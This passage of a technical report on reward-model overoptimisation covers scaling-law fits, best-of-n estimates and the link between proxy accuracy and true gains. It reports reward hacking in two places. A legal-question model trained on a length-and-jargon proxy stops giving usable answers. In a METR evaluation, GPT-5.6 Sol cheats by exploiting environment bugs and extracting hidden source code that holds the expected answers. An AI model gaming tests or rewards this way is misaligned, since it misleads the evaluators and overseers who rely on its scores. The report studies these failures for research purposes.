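The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tasks, ignoring the reward model's score worked best. The right weight for the penalty therefore depends on how reliable the reward model is for the task. In a separate test on GSM8K with n = 512, accuracy was 72.5% when the penalty had 20% of the total weight and 81.0% when it had 80%.

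Larger predictor networks halved the prediction error, but accuracy at n = 512 was lower, at 78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the smaller ones. Yu and colleagues explain that a predictor that is also accurate on unusual answers can no longer be used to detect them.

Part of the improvement may come from recognising the required format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the predictor rated it as unfamiliar because it did not end in the prescribed format. In another example, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. On questions where good answers look unusual, the penalty could lower their ranking.

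## Do experiments with reward models match the theory?

Experiments with reward models match the theory fairly well for weak selection and less well for strong selection. When developers optimise a language model against a reward model, the true score at first rises roughly in proportion to √KL, as the Gaussian model predicts. In many experiments the true score later falls, which independent Gaussian error can't cause. Most of these experiments take the true score from a second model, because human judgements are expensive.

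### A gold model in place of human judgement

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the founding experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They took an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, and treated its score as the true value V. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

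With the initial model's gold score set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

Best-of-n: gold score = a·√KL − b·KL

Reinforcement learning: gold score = √KL·(a − b·ln √KL)

Gao and colleagues write α and β for a and b. The coefficients differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at √KL = a/(2b) and returns to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence (own derivation). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and it predicted the new results well.

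Larger proxy reward models and more comparison labels led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

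Under reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and then fell at much larger KL divergences than under best-of-n. The researchers conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods. For example, with the proxy that overrates one candidate in 1,000 by ten points, best-of-100 has a KL divergence of 3.6 nats and an average true value of 2.27. The policy that maximises the average score under a KL penalty reaches only about 0.72 at the same divergence, because its exponential weights strongly favour the overrated candidates (own arithmetic).

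### Estimating the curve from one pool

To measure best-of-n directly, an experimenter would repeat the selection many times and average the true values of the picks. OpenAI describes a cheaper method in *Measuring Goodhart's law*. The experimenter draws one pool of N answers, ranks them by proxy score from 1 (lowest) to N, and averages over every possible subset of n answers. The answer with rank i wins a subset if the other n − 1 members all rank below it. Its true value therefore gets the weight

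C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. For the five options at the start of this report, the method gives the following (own arithmetic):

| n | Weight on D, E, A, B, C | Estimated true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 each | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 4.0 |

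Five measurements of true value are enough to estimate the whole curve. The curve falls at the end because the best option, B, has only the second-highest score. When n is close to the pool size N, the estimate depends on very few answers, so a reliable test needs a pool much larger than n.

### The straight part and the bend

The Gaussian model predicts that the pick's average score and true value both grow almost linearly with √KL. For every n from 2 to 60,000, e_n is about 1.3·√KL (own arithmetic), so the average score should be about 1.3·σ_U·√KL and the true value about 1.3·ρ·σ_V·√KL. In the running example, these slopes are 1.63 and 1.04.

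Gao and colleagues interpret the linear coefficient a this way. The proxy score also rose roughly in a straight line, and they attribute the gap between its slope and a to regressional Goodhart. In this report's terms, that gap measures disappointment, not regret. In the running example, disappointment grows by 0.59 per unit of √KL, while regret grows by only 0.26. The interpretation is approximate because a straight line did not fit the proxy scores well.

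The term with b has no counterpart in the Gaussian model. Gao and colleagues also prove that with independent normal error, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. Because it fell in their experiments, they conclude that the errors have some other distribution or that another kind of Goodhart is involved. They expect extremal Goodhart to be mainly responsible. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

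A fall in the gold score doesn't rule out independent error, since rare independent mistakes can produce one. A gold score below the initial model's would rule it out, because selection on a proxy with independent error never does worse than a random pick. Both fitted curves eventually go below zero, but only by extrapolation. The reinforcement-learning results are more suggestive. If training produced the best policy for some KL penalty, the true value would rise throughout under independent error of any shape (own derivation), but real training only approximates that policy.

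Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, show why the correlation determines the start of the curve but not its bend. They reweight a fixed set of items by the exponential of the proxy score and prove that, for small KL, the gain in true value is approximately

A·√KL + B·KL

This has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, with B in place of −b. The first coefficient is √2·ρ·σ_V. If Z is the score rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and V has its average subtracted, the second is

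B = E[VZ²] − ⅔·E[VZ]·E[Z³]

B is zero if V and U are jointly normal (own derivation). Otherwise, two proxies with the same correlation can have different values of B. A negative B means the gain starts to level off.

Choi and colleagues used human ratings in place of true value in their main tests, which covered summaries, translations and stories. They estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. Including B gave smaller errors than using A alone. But the tests stopped at a KL of 0.10 nats, which is weaker selection than picking the better of two answers (0.19 nats). In a small training experiment that used a reward model as the true value, the gain was about half what the reweighting would achieve at the same KL. Choi and colleagues make no claims about strong optimisation.

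### Does accuracy predict regret?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it prefers the better of two answers. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, derived what accuracy should imply if V and X are independent and normal. They express the link as an integral and solve it numerically, but it has an exact solution (own derivation):

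ρ = sin(π·(accuracy − ½))

This is the earlier formula for choosing between two candidates, solved for ρ. It gives the following (own arithmetic):

| Accuracy on random pairs | ρ | Share of the score gain that is real, ρ² | Share of the attainable gain lost, 1 − ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 10% | 69% |
| 70% | 0.59 | 35% | 41% |
| 80% | 0.81 | 65% | 19% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 90% | 5% |

To test the link, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each served as the gold model in turn, with the other nine as proxies. For each of the 90 pairs, they divided the gain from optimising the proxy by the gain from optimising the gold model directly. Under the Gaussian model, this ratio equals ρ for best-of-n.

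If the Gaussian model were right for all 90 pairs, a more accurate proxy would always give a larger share, so the rank correlation between accuracy and share would be 1, apart from measurement noise. The measured correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n with 1,280 answers and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. An appendix gives 0.48 for reinforcement learning with the same reward models and no KL penalty, so the reinforcement learning figure is quite uncertain. Accuracy was therefore a useful guide, but proxies with similar accuracy could have very different regrets.

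The choice of test prompts also mattered. Best-of-n results on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics prompts, but only 0.29 with accuracy on chat prompts. Comparing five answers per prompt instead of two helped slightly.

The shape of the curve depended on the gold model too. Under best-of-n, the gold score hardly fell when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but it fell for nearly every proxy when 15% of the gold model's training labels were flipped. Wen and colleagues suggest that regressional Goodhart dominates in the first case and that other kinds contribute in the second. Both results came from the same method and the same group of reward models, so results from a single gold model may not hold for others.

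Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a case where the more accurate judge gave the worse result. They trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. The stand-in for true value was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit. It agreed with 79% of held-out votes.

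Smaller judges learned from the gold judge's verdicts. Some reasoned before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on human-written stories at every size tested. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold judge gave higher ratings to the writers trained with verdict-only judges.

Training raised one reasoning judge's accuracy from 60% to 83%. Under the Gaussian formula, these accuracies correspond to correlations of 0.31 and 0.86, so the trained judge should have been much better for any amount of selection. The writer it trained reached a gold rating of 803 but then fell to 501. At that point, the writer trained by the untrained judge had a rating of 542. On the Elo scale, the fall from 803 to 501 means that the earlier version of the writer would win about 85% of comparisons with the later one (own arithmetic).

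This doesn't show that reasoning makes judges worse, because the two kinds of judge also differed in training method. The gold judge also gave only verdicts, so it may have shared some preferences with the verdict-only judges (own inference). A smaller follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive. The fall from 803 to 501 doesn't depend on comparing the two kinds of judge, and it is the pattern Gao and colleagues saw.

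### More labels and fresh labels

Gao and colleagues found that more labels help but gave no formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used the score of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true value, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true value reached at any n up to 8,192.

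This peak followed a + b·√(ln M) closely, with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest proxies, a + b·ln M fitted about equally well. The two curves are hard to tell apart over this range because √(ln M) is almost a straight line in ln M. For the larger proxies, the square root fitted slightly better.

The theory behind the formula is similar to the earlier bound on the largest of n errors, with true values in place of errors. Suppose the true values of the answers are independent and normal. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the others. A chooser can therefore do no better on average than picking the best of those 2M, which gains at most about σ_V·√(2 ln 2M). As before, a KL limit separately caps the gain at σ_V·√(2·KL).

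Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL limit that grows with ln M, because a looser limit risks overoptimisation. But this risk doesn't arise in their theory, because the proxy in their proof is the expected true value given the comparisons, so loosening the KL limit can never lower the average true value (own derivation). The theory helps to explain how high the gold score peaks, but not why it falls afterwards.

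Another approach is to collect fresh labels as training proceeds. If the coefficients stay the same and √KL adds up across rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that splitting training into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold score by b·√KL·ln k, though the losses from regressional Goodhart remain.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, using an expert reward as the measure of true value. Each update with fresh labels brought the proxy back into agreement with the expert reward, but training overoptimised the updated proxy within 200 steps every time. Another proxy, trained by distillation on a similar amount of data, was significantly more robust.

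### A legal model that stopped answering

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) tracked the correlation between proxy and true value while training Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions from the LegalBench benchmark. The correct answer stood in for true value. The proxy was a hand-written formula that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, rather than a learned reward model.

The rolling correlation stayed near zero and ended at −0.02. The proxy score climbed steadily, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%. After training, the model gave an answer in the required form for only 11% of questions, down from 90% before. Its responses had grown to the 256-token limit, and the answer was supposed to come last. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or ran out of room. They ran the training only once.

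The correlation didn't reveal this collapse, partly because true value was scored during training as 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a missing one. Before training, the model was right on 50% of the test questions and wrong on 40%, so it averaged 0.10. After training, it averaged about 0.04 (own arithmetic). On this scale, a model that guesses scores only slightly lower if it stops answering, even though a user who needs an answer loses a lot.

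If we count a missing answer as a failure, accuracy fell far below its starting point, which doesn't fit independent error. Longer responses raised the score but left less room for an answer, which lowered the true value. The near-zero correlation was already a good reason not to use this proxy, but it didn't show how large the loss would be.

Early in training, accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% to 33% while the reported KL divergence rose from 0.001 to 0.007 nats. A divergence of 0.007 nats between whole responses can't change the probability of any event by more than 6 percentage points (own derivation), so the reported figure is probably an average per token. Chance may also explain part of the drop, because the test set had only 84 questions. Wen and colleagues calculate KL with base-2 logarithms, so KL values from different experiments can't be compared without checking their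 units.

### When a high score doesn't reflect ability

The treatment of failures matters even more in an evaluation by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

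The estimate depends on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

These figures show a gap between the score on a set of tasks and the ability the tasks are meant to measure. They don't test the noise model, because METR didn't select among candidates with known true values, and the distribution of the errors can't be determined from the results. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate the AI model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks.
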